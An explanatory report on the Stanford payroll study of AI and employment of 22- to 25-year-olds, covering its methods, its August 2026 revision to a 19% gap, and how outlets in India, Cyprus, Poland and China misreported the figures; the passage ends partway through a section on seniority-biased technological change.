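# Reactions to the Stanford study of AI and entry-level employment, August 2026

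## What the Stanford study measured and where the 13% comes from

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have tried to work out whether generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, is putting people out of work. Much of the American debate is about people starting their careers, and much of that goes back to *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a working paper released in August 2025 by three Stanford University economists (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). It reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to employment of people the same age in the least exposed occupations. The title compares young workers to the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

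The 13% figure describes July 2025, but it was still circulating a year later, when the business outlet BusinessToday wrote of an "AI hiring crisis" on 7 August 2026. On 12 August, the Stanford researchers released a revised version of the study, with payroll data through June 2026, in which the headline gap is 19%. The 13% is a gap between two groups of young workers, not the share of entry-level jobs lost. Total employment of 22 to 25 year olds in the study's data has fallen only about 2% since ChatGPT came out.

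### The payroll records

The data come from ADP, a company that runs payroll for American employers with more than 26 million workers between them. The authors use only part of this. They keep firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 onwards, and within those firms the full-time employees under 70, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million people a month. For each person they can see age, base pay and usually a job title, which ADP's researchers translate into a standard occupation code. About 30% of the records lack a title. In 2025 the authors dropped those workers; in the August 2026 revision they fill many of the gaps from the same worker's earlier or later records. (That change matters more than it sounds.)

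Payroll data is attractive for its size. The US government's monthly household survey, the Current Population Survey, reached 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages each month, while the ADP sample, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out, included 250,000 to 350,000 aged 22 to 25 alone. Dividing the household survey by age and occupation leaves many groups too small to support conclusions. Payroll records also arrive quickly and do not depend on what people write about themselves on professional networking sites.

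The sample may not be representative of the country. In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge that it has too many manufacturers and wholesalers, too few shops, hotels and restaurants, and hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees. It also includes only firms that survived, so one that closed in 2024 is left out, and surviving firms tend to grow. Employment in the sample rose 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1% growth in national payrolls. The raw records are proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis from scratch, though the authors' lab publishes occupation-level results every month. ADP is a corporate affiliate of that lab and may review the paper to keep confidential information out of it.

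### Which jobs count as exposed

The records do not show which employers use AI, so the study uses occupation ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2024 paper in *Science* by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues. Eloundou's group took the tasks listed for each occupation in O*NET, a US government database, and had the language model GPT-4 rate every task, with human raters as a check. Roughly, a task counts as 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality, as 0.5 if that saving would need extra software built around the model, and as 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is an average over its tasks.

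The Stanford study ranks occupations by this score and divides them into quintiles, the fifth being the most exposed. Each quintile has about the same number of occupations, but the number of workers varies widely between quintiles. The shares below come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a web page with monthly updates of the study's main series.

| Exposure quintile | Some of its occupations | Share of sample employment, November 2022 |
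|---|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | Housekeeping cleaners, construction labourers, plumbers | 6.4% |
| 2 | Nursing assistants, cashiers, electricians | 13.7% |
| 3 | Registered nurses, truck drivers, retail salespeople | 13.9% |
| 4 | Marketing and sales managers | 27.7% |
| 5 (most exposed) | Software developers, customer service representatives | 38.3% |

The "most exposed fifth" accounts for closer to two fifths of the jobs. The 13% is measured against the least exposed fifth, a small group of mostly manual occupations.

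The rating is a judgement about what a language model could do, not what any employer has done, so a programmer whose company forbids AI tools still counts as fully exposed. Highly rated occupations also have plenty else in common, such as office work and degrees. At least the choice of rating does not seem to drive the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternatives, and under each of them employment of 22 to 25 year olds in the most exposed quintile had fallen by 10 to 13% since November 2022, while employment in the least exposed quintiles grew.

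### Why ages 22 to 25

The study divides workers into six age bands, the youngest being 22 to 25. Many people in exposed occupations start their first proper job at these ages, often straight after a degree. The authors theorize that AI might hit this band first because new graduates offer mostly codified knowledge, the kind that people can write down and teach in a classroom. A language model learns from text, so it should be best at replacing this kind of knowledge. Tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice on the job, should be harder to replace.

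Older workers serve as a comparison. Programmers aged 45 and 23 face the same interest rates and the same swings in demand for software. If employment falls only among the younger ones, a general slump in software is a less convincing explanation. It is still possible, because employers in a slump often stop hiring before they lay anyone off.

The people in the age band change over time. Someone who was 24 in November 2022 was 27 or 28 by June 2026 and had moved into an older band, as had roughly nine in ten of the others who were in the band at the start. Employment in the band falls whenever employers take on fewer newcomers than the number of workers who age out, even if nobody loses a job.

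### The regressions behind 13% and 16%

Suppose young programmers work mostly at technology companies, and technology companies suffered more than others when interest rates rose in 2022. Employment of exposed young workers would fall relative to that of young plumbers even if AI did not exist. The 2025 versions of the study deal with this by comparing exposure quintiles inside the same firm in the same month. For workers aged 22 to 25, the authors model the number employed, y, at firm f, in exposure quintile q, in month t:

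log E[y(f,q,t)] = α(f,q) + β(f,t) + γ(q,t)

The α term is the firm's usual level of staffing in that quintile. The β term accounts for anything that affects the whole firm that month, such as a lost contract or a hiring freeze. After accounting for both, γ measures the change in a quintile's employment since October 2022 relative to the least exposed quintile. A company that cuts its young staff by a fifth in every kind of job therefore contributes nothing to γ, while one that stops hiring young programmers but keeps hiring young warehouse workers does contribute to it.

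With data to July 2025, γ for the most exposed quintile came out at minus 12 log points, and the abstract gave this as a 13% relative decline. In the version of 13 November 2025, with data to September 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had 15 log points and a headline of 16%. (A log point is a hundredth of a natural logarithm, close to one percent for small changes. Strictly, a fall of 12 log points is a fall of 11.3%, and a fall of 15 is 13.9%. The published 13% and 16% are what the same log points give for a rise, so as declines they are slightly too high. Nothing in the argument hangs on it.)

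The adjustment removes shocks to firms but not shocks to occupations within firms. If a company hired too many programmers during the pandemic and then stopped hiring them, the firm term does not account for the change, as the authors noted in 2025. The original regression covered only firms with at least ten workers aged 22 to 25 in every month, which excluded many small employers.

### Why 13% did not become 19%

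In the August 2026 revision, the authors lead with a simpler number, the kept-pace shortfall. They count all 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles, do the same for the three least exposed, and calculate how far the first group is below where it would be if it had grown at the same rate as the second. They don't use a regression or adjust for what happened to each firm. The shortfall was 15% with the July 2025 data and 19% in June 2026.

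| Payroll data through | Regression: most against least exposed quintile, adjusted for shocks to each firm | Kept-pace shortfall: two most against three least exposed quintiles, simple headcounts |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| September 2025 | 16% | – |
| June 2026 | about 5% or 7%, depending on which firms count | 19% |

The authors report that the gap grew by four points, from 15% to 19%, with both figures taken from the same column. "From 13% to 19%" compares figures from different columns, so the apparent six-point growth mixes eleven months of change in the labour market with a change of measure.

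The updated regression does not support the claim that the 13% decline has got worse. In an appendix to the revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues rerun the August 2025 regression on the current data, with its original rules about which firms to include. The estimate for the most exposed quintile shrinks to minus 5.3 log points, with a p-value of 0.26, so chance alone could quite easily produce a gap of that size. A looser rule about which firms to include gives minus 6.8 log points, which is statistically significant. The estimate for the fourth quintile grew in size, from minus 10.5 log points in the original to minus 12.8. The researchers attribute the sensitivity of the results to changes in how they prepare the data: a better match between ADP's job codes and the exposure rating, and the filled-in job titles.

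They say they changed the headline because the kept-pace measure "requires no modeling choices". That is a fair reason, and the raw gap is clearly the more robust of the two findings. But the old measure would have produced a much less striking headline on the new data, and the adjustment for firm shocks was the main thing that made the 13% more than a raw comparison. Readers in August 2026 have less reason than they did in August 2025 to rule out that part of the gap comes from which firms young exposed workers worked for.

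Even the comparison of 15% with 19% is slightly uncertain. The study dates the 15% to the "July 2025 data vintage", and if the researchers calculated it before they began filling in missing job titles, some of the widening could come from the new titles. In June 2026, young employment in the most exposed quintile was at 88% of its November 2022 level with the titles filled in and at 92% without them. But the revision also tracks the gap between the most and least exposed occupations month by month within a single data set, and that gap widens too, to about 18 percentage points by the middle of 2026. The widening therefore looks real, though its exact size is less certain.

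### The 19% worked through

For every 100 exposed workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, there were 89 by June 2026, a fall of about 11%. Over the same period, the number of less-exposed workers of the same age grew by about 10%, from 100 to 110. If the exposed group had grown at that rate, it would also have reached 110, so its actual size of 89 is 19% lower than it would have been.

So 21 jobs are missing for every 110 that might have existed. Eleven of the 21 existed in 2022 and have since disappeared. The other ten are growth that other occupations had and exposed occupations didn't. Counting them as missing assumes that exposed occupations would otherwise have grown like the rest. If hospitals and builders hired many more people for unrelated reasons, the shortfall would widen even if nothing changed at software companies.

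The fall in actual headcount is a simpler and smaller figure. It was 6% by July 2025 and 11% by June 2026. ADP Research, the payroll company's research arm, gave the 6% figure in its own summary of the study. The 2025 versions also include a figure of "nearly 20%", which is easy to confuse with the 19%. It is the drop in the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 from a peak in late 2022.

For 22 to 25 year olds as a whole, the fall in the exposed quintiles and the growth in the others nearly cancel. The exposed quintiles held about 57% of the group's jobs in November 2022, so an 11% fall there cut the group's total by roughly 6 percentage points, and growth in the remaining 43% added back a little over 4. The exact net change in the study is a fall of 1.9%. That is still a poor result, because employment grew in every older age band over the same period, by as much as 11% for people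 aged 35 to 40.

Employment in the sample grew by about 6% across workers of all ages, and by about 4% even in the most exposed quintile. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the differences between exposure groups for all ages combined as "modest". People aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample in November 2022, so a large change in their employment can have little effect on the total.

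### The six facts and the authors' caution

Every version of the study lists six facts, but the six have changed. In 2025 the first was the decline in employment among young workers in exposed jobs, and the fourth was the firm-shock regression. The August 2026 version moves the regression to a discussion of alternative explanations. Its six facts are as follows.

1. The authors find no evidence of widespread, economy-wide job losses from AI.
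2. In AI-exposed occupations, 22 to 25 year olds hold 19% fewer jobs than they would if their numbers had grown as fast as those of people the same age in less-exposed work, and among experienced workers there is no gap of that kind.
3. The gap has widened steadily since the authors first reported it in August 2025.
4. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, not from more people leaving or losing those jobs.
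5. The declines cluster in occupations where people use AI mostly to do tasks in a worker's place, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mostly to help the worker, a distinction the authors take from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude.
6. The adjustment shows up in the number of people employed and hardly at all in base pay, which excludes bonuses, overtime and company shares.

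None of the six is a claim that AI caused the gap. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the summary that accompanied the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write, "These are descriptive patterns, not causal estimates of the effect of AI." The study sorts occupations by a rating and tracks what happens to them, so the gap also reflects any other differences between highly rated occupations and the rest.

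The authors think AI is a serious candidate for the cause of the gap. In both 2025 and 2026, they wrote that the results are consistent with generative AI having begun to affect entry-level employment. But they have become more cautious about ruling out other explanations. In the August 2025 abstract, they called the results "robust to alternative explanations". In the 2026 abstract, they still list several explanations that do not account for the gap, but add that it shrinks when they control for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that national surveys show less of it.

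In a February 2026 update to the study, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that, with the broadest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. The lab thinks the earlier declines probably had causes other than AI.

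## How BusinessToday and other outlets reported it

The Indian business magazine Business Today published *The AI hiring crisis* (2026) on 7 August under the byline "Business Today Desk". The headline continued "Why entry-level jobs are disappearing first". The short article comes almost entirely from a podcast interview that Erik Brynjolfsson, the first-named author of the Stanford study, gave to the consulting firm McKinsey, which the desk acknowledges in the second paragraph. It cites no other economist. It appeared five days before the August 2026 revision, so it could not have included the revision's 19% figure.

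The desk says that AI automates tasks, not whole occupations, and that companies are recruiting fewer juniors because much of the routine work they give them is easy to automate. The rest of the account is Brynjolfsson's advice to companies and graduates, including his slogan "amplifying intention" and his call for more investment in education and training.

### What Brynjolfsson told McKinsey

McKinsey's transcript *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?* is mostly about how companies can get more out of AI and measure what they get. The Stanford study takes up only a few exchanges. Brynjolfsson says the researchers ranked about 700 occupations by exposure, and that young workers in the top 150 had "about a 13 percent drop in employment" in the study's first version. He adds that the drop "is 16 or 17 percent now".

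Business Today copied these figures correctly, but Brynjolfsson had left out the word "relative", so his listeners would not have known that the 13% was a gap between two groups of young workers. The outlet could hardly have restored a qualification that the study's own author had dropped. However, it loosened the claim a little further by writing that employment "in these occupations" fell by around 13%. Taken literally, that covers programmers of every age, and employment in the most exposed quintile has grown when all ages are counted together.

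The "16 or 17" figure went out of date almost at once. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had published 16% in November 2025. Brynjolfsson probably gave the interview in late spring or early summer, since he mentions a graduating student who had come to his office a month before. By 12 August, he and his colleagues were leading with 19%, on a different measure. Someone who read the article and then the revision would naturally mistake 13, 16 and 19 for one rising series.

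Several smaller details changed between the transcript and the article.

| Brynjolfsson in the interview | The desk's version |
|---|---|
| The workers were aged 22 to 25 | They were aged 22 to 26 |
| "a lot of jobs being destroyed" | AI "is destroying some jobs" |
| A graduating student had no job lined up, and neither did her friends | Neither she nor many of her classmates had jobs |
| Managers need to regroup tasks, but the first instinct of most is to replace staff | Employers "are increasingly redesigning jobs instead of eliminating them outright" |
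| Many companies are already turning from pyramids into diamonds, with fewer people at the bottom | A "report" warns that companies may gradually do so |

Two of the changes make the situation sound milder than Brynjolfsson did. The wrong age range is harmless. The line about redesigning jobs is a real error, because it presents Brynjolfsson's advice as a description of what employers do, when he had complained that most of them do the opposite. The desk reports that complaint a few paragraphs later without noticing the conflict. The remark about diamonds came up in conversation, not in a report, and calling it a "report" makes it sound like a research finding.

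The desk added a forecast about pay. When McKinsey's interviewer asked about wages, Brynjolfsson replied, "We did not see a big change in wages compared with employment." The desk wrote that wages "have not yet" fallen comparably, "indicating that companies are slowing recruitment before making deeper changes to compensation". Nothing in the interview supports the suggestion that pay changes will follow. Employers may adjust entirely through hiring and never touch pay, for instance because they want to keep the juniors they already have. In their August summary, Brynjolfsson and colleagues do write "so far" about base pay, but they also say that they do not know whether the patterns will accelerate, stabilise or reverse. The word "recruitment" also went beyond the interview, where Brynjolfsson had spoken only of shrinking employment, but the revision later reported that the gap does come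 mainly from reduced hiring.

More seriously, the article does not say that the data are American or that the study does not establish cause. Here too the desk followed its source. Brynjolfsson names ADP as the supplier of the data but does not say that the records cover only US workers, and he calls the widening drop "the effect". Earlier in the same conversation he advises companies evaluating AI to look for causal relationships because "you don't want only correlations", a caution that also applies to his 13% figure.

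His co-author did describe the payroll evidence as "Correlations, not causal" in *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026), a set of draft slides dated 15 July on a California State Senate website. Business Today published its article three weeks later, using a single source that did not include this caution.

### Where the "crisis" came from

The word "crisis" does not occur in the McKinsey transcript. Brynjolfsson says "We are not ready" and expects a "very disruptive period", so an editor could defend the word as a summary of his outlook. Fortune, an American business magazine, had also used it before Business Today did, in Lichtenberg (2026), *‘It’s not going away’*, published on 27 June. The headline described Brynjolfsson as the economist who called "the AI entry-level jobs crisis early".

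The second half of Business Today's headline is harder to defend. In the Stanford data, young workers' losses in exposed occupations and gains elsewhere nearly cancel out, so entry-level jobs as a whole are not disappearing. The word "first" also suggests that older workers will follow. McKinsey's interviewer asked Brynjolfsson whether that was only a matter of time, and he called it "a possible future". He also described an alternative in which companies use AI to expand what experienced staff can do.

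Still, Business Today was more careful than some earlier coverage. It kept the phrase "AI-exposed occupations" in its opening paragraph and made clear that the 13% was an early figure. In August 2025, *AI Has Caused Entry-Level Employment to Drop, Says Study* (Mousicos, 2025), on the technology site Tech.co, reported that entry-level employment had dropped 13% "as a result of AI in the workplace". That sentence applies a figure about exposed occupations to every entry-level job and asserts a cause the study had not established. In May 2026, *AI is having ‘a significant and disproportionate’ effect* (Loeb Center, 2026), a notice from the careers office at Amherst College in Massachusetts, gave the 13% as a drop "between 2022 and 2026", though the data behind it stopped in July 2025.

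### Why the story suited Indian readers

India's large IT services companies, such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys, write, test and maintain software for clients abroad. For decades they have recruited graduates, known in India as "freshers", in bulk from college campuses. By the summer of 2026 the business press was already worrying about these recruits. Business Today's article linked to one piece on how "India's fresher hiring is no longer just an IT story" and another on bigger paycheques for people with AI, robotics and drone skills. The American research gave Indian readers an expert explanation for something they could already see around them.

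Outlook Business, another Indian magazine, reported figures from the staffing firm Xpheno on technology openings for people with up to two years' experience. There were 10,000, down from 13,000 in May 2026 and 44% fewer than a year earlier, which implies about 18,000 then. Although the 44% is a bigger drop than any in the Stanford study, it is not comparable with the 13% or the 19%, because job openings swing much more than employment does. Outlook Business named several causes, including AI, global economic uncertainty and supply chain disruption. One of its examples was Reliance Industries, which may have cut new hiring by as many as 90,000 in a financial year. Reliance is a conglomerate with large energy and retail businesses, so software that writes code is unlikely to explain much of that cut.

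Brynjolfsson's remark about pyramids would also have sounded familiar. Phil Fersht, chief executive of the outsourcing analysts HFS Research, had predicted that the "traditional pyramid hiring model" of Indian IT services would "flatten considerably" over three to five years. He expected companies to recruit fewer people for generic work and more graduates who know AI, data engineering or a client's industry.

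The large employers are still recruiting, though. TCS added more than 9,000 employees in the June quarter. In Rediff's *TCS Makes 25,000 Fresher Offers* (2026), an April report from an Indian news site, recruiters suggested that TCS had started the year slowly partly because campuses don't produce enough people with AI and niche skills. One of them said the company was hiring more freshers into a higher-skilled category, where starting salaries run from 800,000 to 1.2 million rupees. TCS was also spending more on subcontractors with scarce skills, since a full-time hire in India takes three or four months to start. An employer's difficulty finding the beginners it wants is a different complaint from the one in Business Today's headline, and it is little evidence of whether AI has replaced any.

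People Matters, an Indian human resources publication, reported that Infosys had kept its annual target for campus hiring. Its chief executive, Salil Parekh, described AI models as "powerful productivity and efficiency tools" for engineers. His optimism is weak evidence because Infosys sells AI services and needs graduates to keep applying, and the company may miss its hiring target. Still, "disappearing" is a poor description of an intake the company plans to maintain.

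Indian readers can get some idea of which jobs to watch from a US payroll study. Indian companies employ many software developers and customer service representatives, and if language models can do part of that work in Boston, they should be able to do it in Bengaluru. The finding about hiring is also useful, because weaker demand for beginners could lead to smaller campus intakes long before any company announces layoffs.

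The study can't show whether AI is reducing entry-level hiring in India, or by how much. Suppose an American bank stops hiring junior programmers in Texas and has a supplier in Hyderabad do the work. Employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs would then fall in the ADP sample and rise in India. If the bank's own engineers instead use AI to do work they used to send abroad, India loses jobs that never appeared in American payroll records. The authors are unsure how well their results generalise even to the rest of the US economy. Chandar's page at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists how the effects of AI will differ across the world as one of his current research questions.

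### Reports on the August 2026 revision

The authors' summary made the revision fairly easy to report. Its title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and in the text they compare 19% with 15% "by this same measure" and warn that the patterns are descriptive. Coverage in Cyprus, Poland and China shows how much of this reached readers.

The Cypriot newspaper Politis published *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds* on its English-language site. In Poland, the technology magazine iMagazine published *Zwijanie drabiny* (2026) ("Rolling up the ladder"). On the same day, 26 August, the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网) carried *斯坦福研究：22~25岁职场新人受AI冲击最大，高等教育可缓冲影响* (2026) ("Stanford study: AI hits workplace newcomers aged 22 to 25 hardest; higher education can cushion the impact"), a story by the technology site IT Home. Six minutes later, the Chinese site DoNews published *斯坦福研究：AI正加剧年轻人入门级就业困境*,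 a one-paragraph brief that it labels as AI-generated. The next day, the Chinese business site Huxiu published *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (2026), a long essay in which a columnist with the pen name Leng Mou (冷眸) argued that young people's difficulties go beyond finding a job.

All five use the 19%.

| Report | Compares 19% with | Mentions no widespread displacement | Warns that the study does not prove cause |
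|---|---|---|---|
| Politis (Cyprus) | 15% | Yes, in the last paragraph | Yes |
| 冷眸 (China) | 15% | Yes, at the start | Yes |
| 凤凰网 (China) | 13%, wrongly | Yes | No |
| DoNews (China) | 13%, wrongly | Yes | No |
| iMagazine (Poland) | 13%, wrongly | Only a remark that the overall job market is fairly balanced | No |

None of the five outlets claims that AI has caused mass unemployment. The common mistake is to compare the revised paper's 19% with last year's headline figure of 13%, rather than with the 15% given for August 2025 in the separate summary. A reporter who read only the abstract and looked up last year's headline could easily make this mistake, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in the abstract that the gap has widened since August 2025 but not what it was then. iMagazine links to the page with the abstract. The abstract does include the caveat that the findings are not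 causal estimates, so reading nothing else doesn't excuse leaving that out.

The wrong pair of figures distorts the trend as well as the size of the increase. iMagazine reported that the phenomenon is accelerating sharply, on the grounds that "the same gap" had been 13% a year before. If that were right, the gap would have grown by about 0.4 percentage points a month up to July 2025 and by more than 0.5 points a month afterwards. On the correct figures, the average pace fell from nearly 0.5 points a month to a little under 0.4. These are crude averages of rounded numbers, so they don't prove a slowdown, but they don't support the claim of acceleration either.

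iMagazine also wrote that companies have simply stopped recruiting juniors. The arithmetic rules that out. Most people who were 22 to 25 in November 2022 have since aged out of the band, so without new recruits the exposed group would have all but vanished from the payroll records. It shrank by about 11%, which means that employers are still hiring young people into these jobs in large numbers.

凤凰网 and DoNews both describe the 19% as a difference in the employment rate, which normally means the share of people who have a job. The study counts people on payrolls and has no information on those without work. DoNews also wrongly says that young workers' employment is 19% below that of senior staff, when the study compares them with people the same age in less-exposed occupations. The DoNews brief covers nearly the same points as the IT Home story in the same order, so the model may well have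 been summarising that story. If so, it repeated the employment-rate error and introduced the one about senior staff.

Both reports also say that higher education softens the effect of AI on employment, and DoNews calls this confirmed. The authors' summary lists education among the reasons for caution, because differences in schooling, rather than AI, may explain part of the gap. This does not show that a degree protects anyone. 冷眸 noticed the difference and warned readers that the result does not make graduates immune.

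Politis gives an accurate account, but its headline, which describes AI as "hitting" young workers, isn't supported by the article, which says the findings do not prove AI is responsible. Politis also gives the correct figure of 15% but attributes it to the previous version of the research, although the versions published in 2025 led with 13% and 16%.

The most careful of the five is the essay by 冷眸, who opens with the finding of no mass unemployment and tells readers not to take the 19% to mean that 19% of young people have lost their jobs to AI. The essay does, however, wrongly describe the gap as relative to a historical trend. 冷眸 also discusses weak hiring across the US economy and the end of the post-pandemic boom in technology jobs, and imagines a company that had planned to hire five beginners and now hires three. In this example, nobody loses a job and no newspaper reports it, but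 that year's graduates find fewer openings. Even so, 冷眸 concludes that there is not yet enough evidence to say AI has created a youth employment crisis.

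## The case that AI is reducing the hiring of beginners

In June 2026, six weeks before the revision came out, Erik Brynjolfsson gave Fortune a short answer to critics who had called the gap a blip. "Whatever it is," he said, "it's not going away." The first three words leave the cause open, but persistence is evidence of a kind. A correction after a hiring boom should end once firms have worked off the excess. AI tools have kept improving and spreading, so a gap caused by AI should keep growing. Lichtenberg, who conducted the interview, reported from payroll data to April 2026 that employment of 22 to 25 year olds was shrinking by 3.8% a year in highly exposed occupations and growing by 2% a year in the least exposed. (He also gave a fall of 1.7% in a year for workers aged 31 to 34, who are hardly beginners.)

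Nela Richardson, ADP's chief economist, takes a similar view. She calls AI's overall effect on jobs "modest" but says that "dramatic differences emerge" when workers are sorted by career stage. She says AI disrupts tasks from the bottom up rather than jobs from the top down, and that employment grows where AI amplifies what people can do. Her agreement provides limited extra support because she and Brynjolfsson are research partners and use the same payroll records.

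The August 2026 revision adds evidence for this view. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the losses fall on the young and cluster in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI. Higher interest rates or a shift to remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. Each piece of evidence, taken alone, can be explained without AI, so the case depends on how well the pieces fit together.

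### Fewer hires, not more departures

Employment can fall even when fewer people leave, if hiring falls by more. Suppose a company has 100 young programmers, and in a normal year 30 leave and 30 join. If 26 leave and 20 join the next year, the company ends that year with 94.

That is roughly what happened in the ADP sample. The researchers counted a hire when someone appeared on a firm's payroll who had not been there the month before, and a separation when someone disappeared from it. They added these up over twelve months and divided by the size of the group a year earlier. Since 2022 both rates have fallen at every age and exposure level, a pattern economists call a low-hire, low-fire market. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Hiring fell further in the highly exposed occupations, and that gap opened after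 2022.

If AI were irrelevant and employers had only become more cautious, hiring of young people should have slowed by similar amounts in both kinds of work. The result also fits common sense about how a manager would use a language model, since leaving a junior post unfilled is easier than dismissing the person in it.

But employers who are overstaffed or nervous do the same thing, so the test shows how the gap arose but not much about why. Hiring and departures also depend on each other, since there are fewer vacancies to fill when fewer people quit. And a general hiring freeze could hurt exposed occupations more, because more of their workers need a degree and so start at 22 or later. The Stanford researchers reply that they see a similar split in occupations that don't require a degree and among 18 to 21 year olds, though the second group is small and its numbers fluctuate.

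### What people use AI for

The most direct evidence of how AI could reduce this hiring comes from records of what people ask Claude to do. Anthropic publishes an index that matches conversations to tasks in the US government's occupational database and sorts them by type. Automating use includes telling Claude to format a document and taking the result, or pasting in one error message after another until a program runs. Drafting a plan with Claude, asking it for an explanation and having it check finished work count as complementary use.

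Brynjolfsson and colleagues scored each occupation on automating use, complementary use and overall use of AI. For each age band, they then regressed employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 on all three scores together. The table shows the percentage change in employment associated with a score one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation measures how widely occupations' scores are spread around the average). Asterisks mark statistically significant estimates at the 5% level.

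| Age | Automating use, March 2025 index | Automating use, later indexes | Complementary use, March 2025 index | Complementary use, later indexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8* | −8.4* | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6* | −4.1* | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | −1.8 | +1.4 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | −1.8* | +0.4 | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | −0.8 | +2.4* | +2.4* |
| 50 and over | −0.6 | −0.4 | +1.5 | +1.4* |

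Occupations that stand out for using AI to automate work had about 10% lower employment growth among their youngest workers, and the association almost disappears by age 50. This is the hardest result for sceptics to explain, because if AI had nothing to do with the gap, there would be no particular reason for the way people use chatbots to predict which occupations lost young staff, or for that association to weaken steadily with age.

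The estimates in the complementary column are weaker. Workers over 40 gained only a percent or two where complementary use was high. The estimate for 22- to 25-year-olds is close to zero and changes sign between indexes. For experienced workers, these figures support Richardson's claim that employment grows where AI amplifies people's abilities, but they don't show that complementary use creates jobs for beginners.

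The measure has several limitations. It covers one company's model, whose users may not resemble the workforce, and it records the subject of a conversation rather than the user's job. A student who asks Claude to fix a script adds to the score for programmers. The two kinds of use are also hard to separate. The programmer pasting in error messages is still involved in the work, and may be more useful to an employer than before.

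Some of the classifications look odd as well. In the March 2025 index, general maintenance and repair workers are among the occupations with the most complementary use. Supervisors of office staff are among the most automated in that index but among the most complementary in the later ones. The two scores also partly reflect how much people use Claude at all. Occupations in the least automated group averaged 0.05% of conversations each, compared with 0.73% in the most automated group. The regression adjusts for overall use, and the results were similar after occupations with little use were dropped.

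The later indexes also include requests that companies' own software sends to Claude, which is closer to what an employer would do to replace labour. The result for young workers barely changed. The regression can't rule out that the tasks people readily delegate to a chatbot are also the ones that companies find easy to standardise, centralise or send abroad.

### States that use Claude most

If AI is the cause, losses should be worse where people use more of it. The researchers tested this by comparing states rather than firms, because ADP removes firms' identities from the data, so they can't look up which ones adopted AI. They divided each state's Claude use by the size of its labour force and sorted the states into four tiers.

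In the leading tier of states, those that use Claude most, employment of 22 to 25 year olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 19% from November 2022. This is a fall in headcount, unlike the study's headline 19%, which measures how far employment fell short of keeping pace. The national fall for the same group was 12%, and the states that use Claude least had the smallest decline. If AI were irrelevant, the declines should have been similar across all four tiers.

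The comparison between states is consistent with the AI explanation, but it is the weakest of the tests. It does not control for other differences between the states. Those with many technology companies probably use Claude heavily, and they would also suffer most from a slump in technology hiring. The comparison also uses falls in headcount, which can mislead. In a separate breakdown by region, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast, but the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles was 26 points in both, because employment in the least exposed quintile grew more in the Northeast.

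### Codified and tacit knowledge

According to the Stanford study, AI would hurt a 23-year-old and spare a 45-year-old in the same occupation because the younger worker offers mostly codified knowledge, while the older one offers more tacit knowledge.

A new graduate in software development knows programming languages, standard algorithms and how to write a function that meets a specification, all of which is in textbooks and documentation. A senior developer also knows that the billing system breaks if anyone changes a certain table, which requests from the sales team are worth resisting, and when a design that looks fine will cause trouble in two years. Most of this was never written down. A model that writes the function in seconds competes with the graduate but assists the senior developer, who can tell whether the function is any good.

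To test this, the researchers had one of OpenAI's models, GPT-5.4-mini, read 7,514 job titles and descriptions from ADP and score each from 1 to 10 on codified and on tacit knowledge. They averaged the scores by occupation and classified each occupation as high or low in each kind of knowledge. The appendix describes this method, but the main text describes a slightly different one, an index built from required education, work experience and government data on occupations. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations high in codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in occupations high in tacit knowledge.

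Both results go in the predicted direction. But the result about codified knowledge is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of an occupation's workers who have a college degree. This is a problem for the theory because that result tests the part about beginners. The result about experienced workers remains significant with the same control.

The failure is hard to interpret. Colleges largely teach codified knowledge, so a control for degrees may remove what the researchers want to measure. Equally, the market for young graduates may have worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, and jobs heavy in codified knowledge may have suffered because graduates do them. The payroll data can't distinguish between these explanations, so for now the mechanism is plausible but only partly supported.

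### Firms that advertised for AI specialists

The theory is also puzzling because, in experiments, AI tends to help beginners most. Brynjolfsson himself co-wrote a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, with the largest gains for novices. If AI makes beginners better value, employers might be expected to want more of them.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, offer a way out. The two Harvard economists point out that an experiment gives everyone a fixed set of tasks, while an employer can take tasks away. In their model, adopting AI changes a firm's demand for juniors in three ways:

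change in junior jobs = − jobs in tasks that AI takes over + change in the labour needed for the tasks juniors keep + jobs in tasks that juniors take over from seniors

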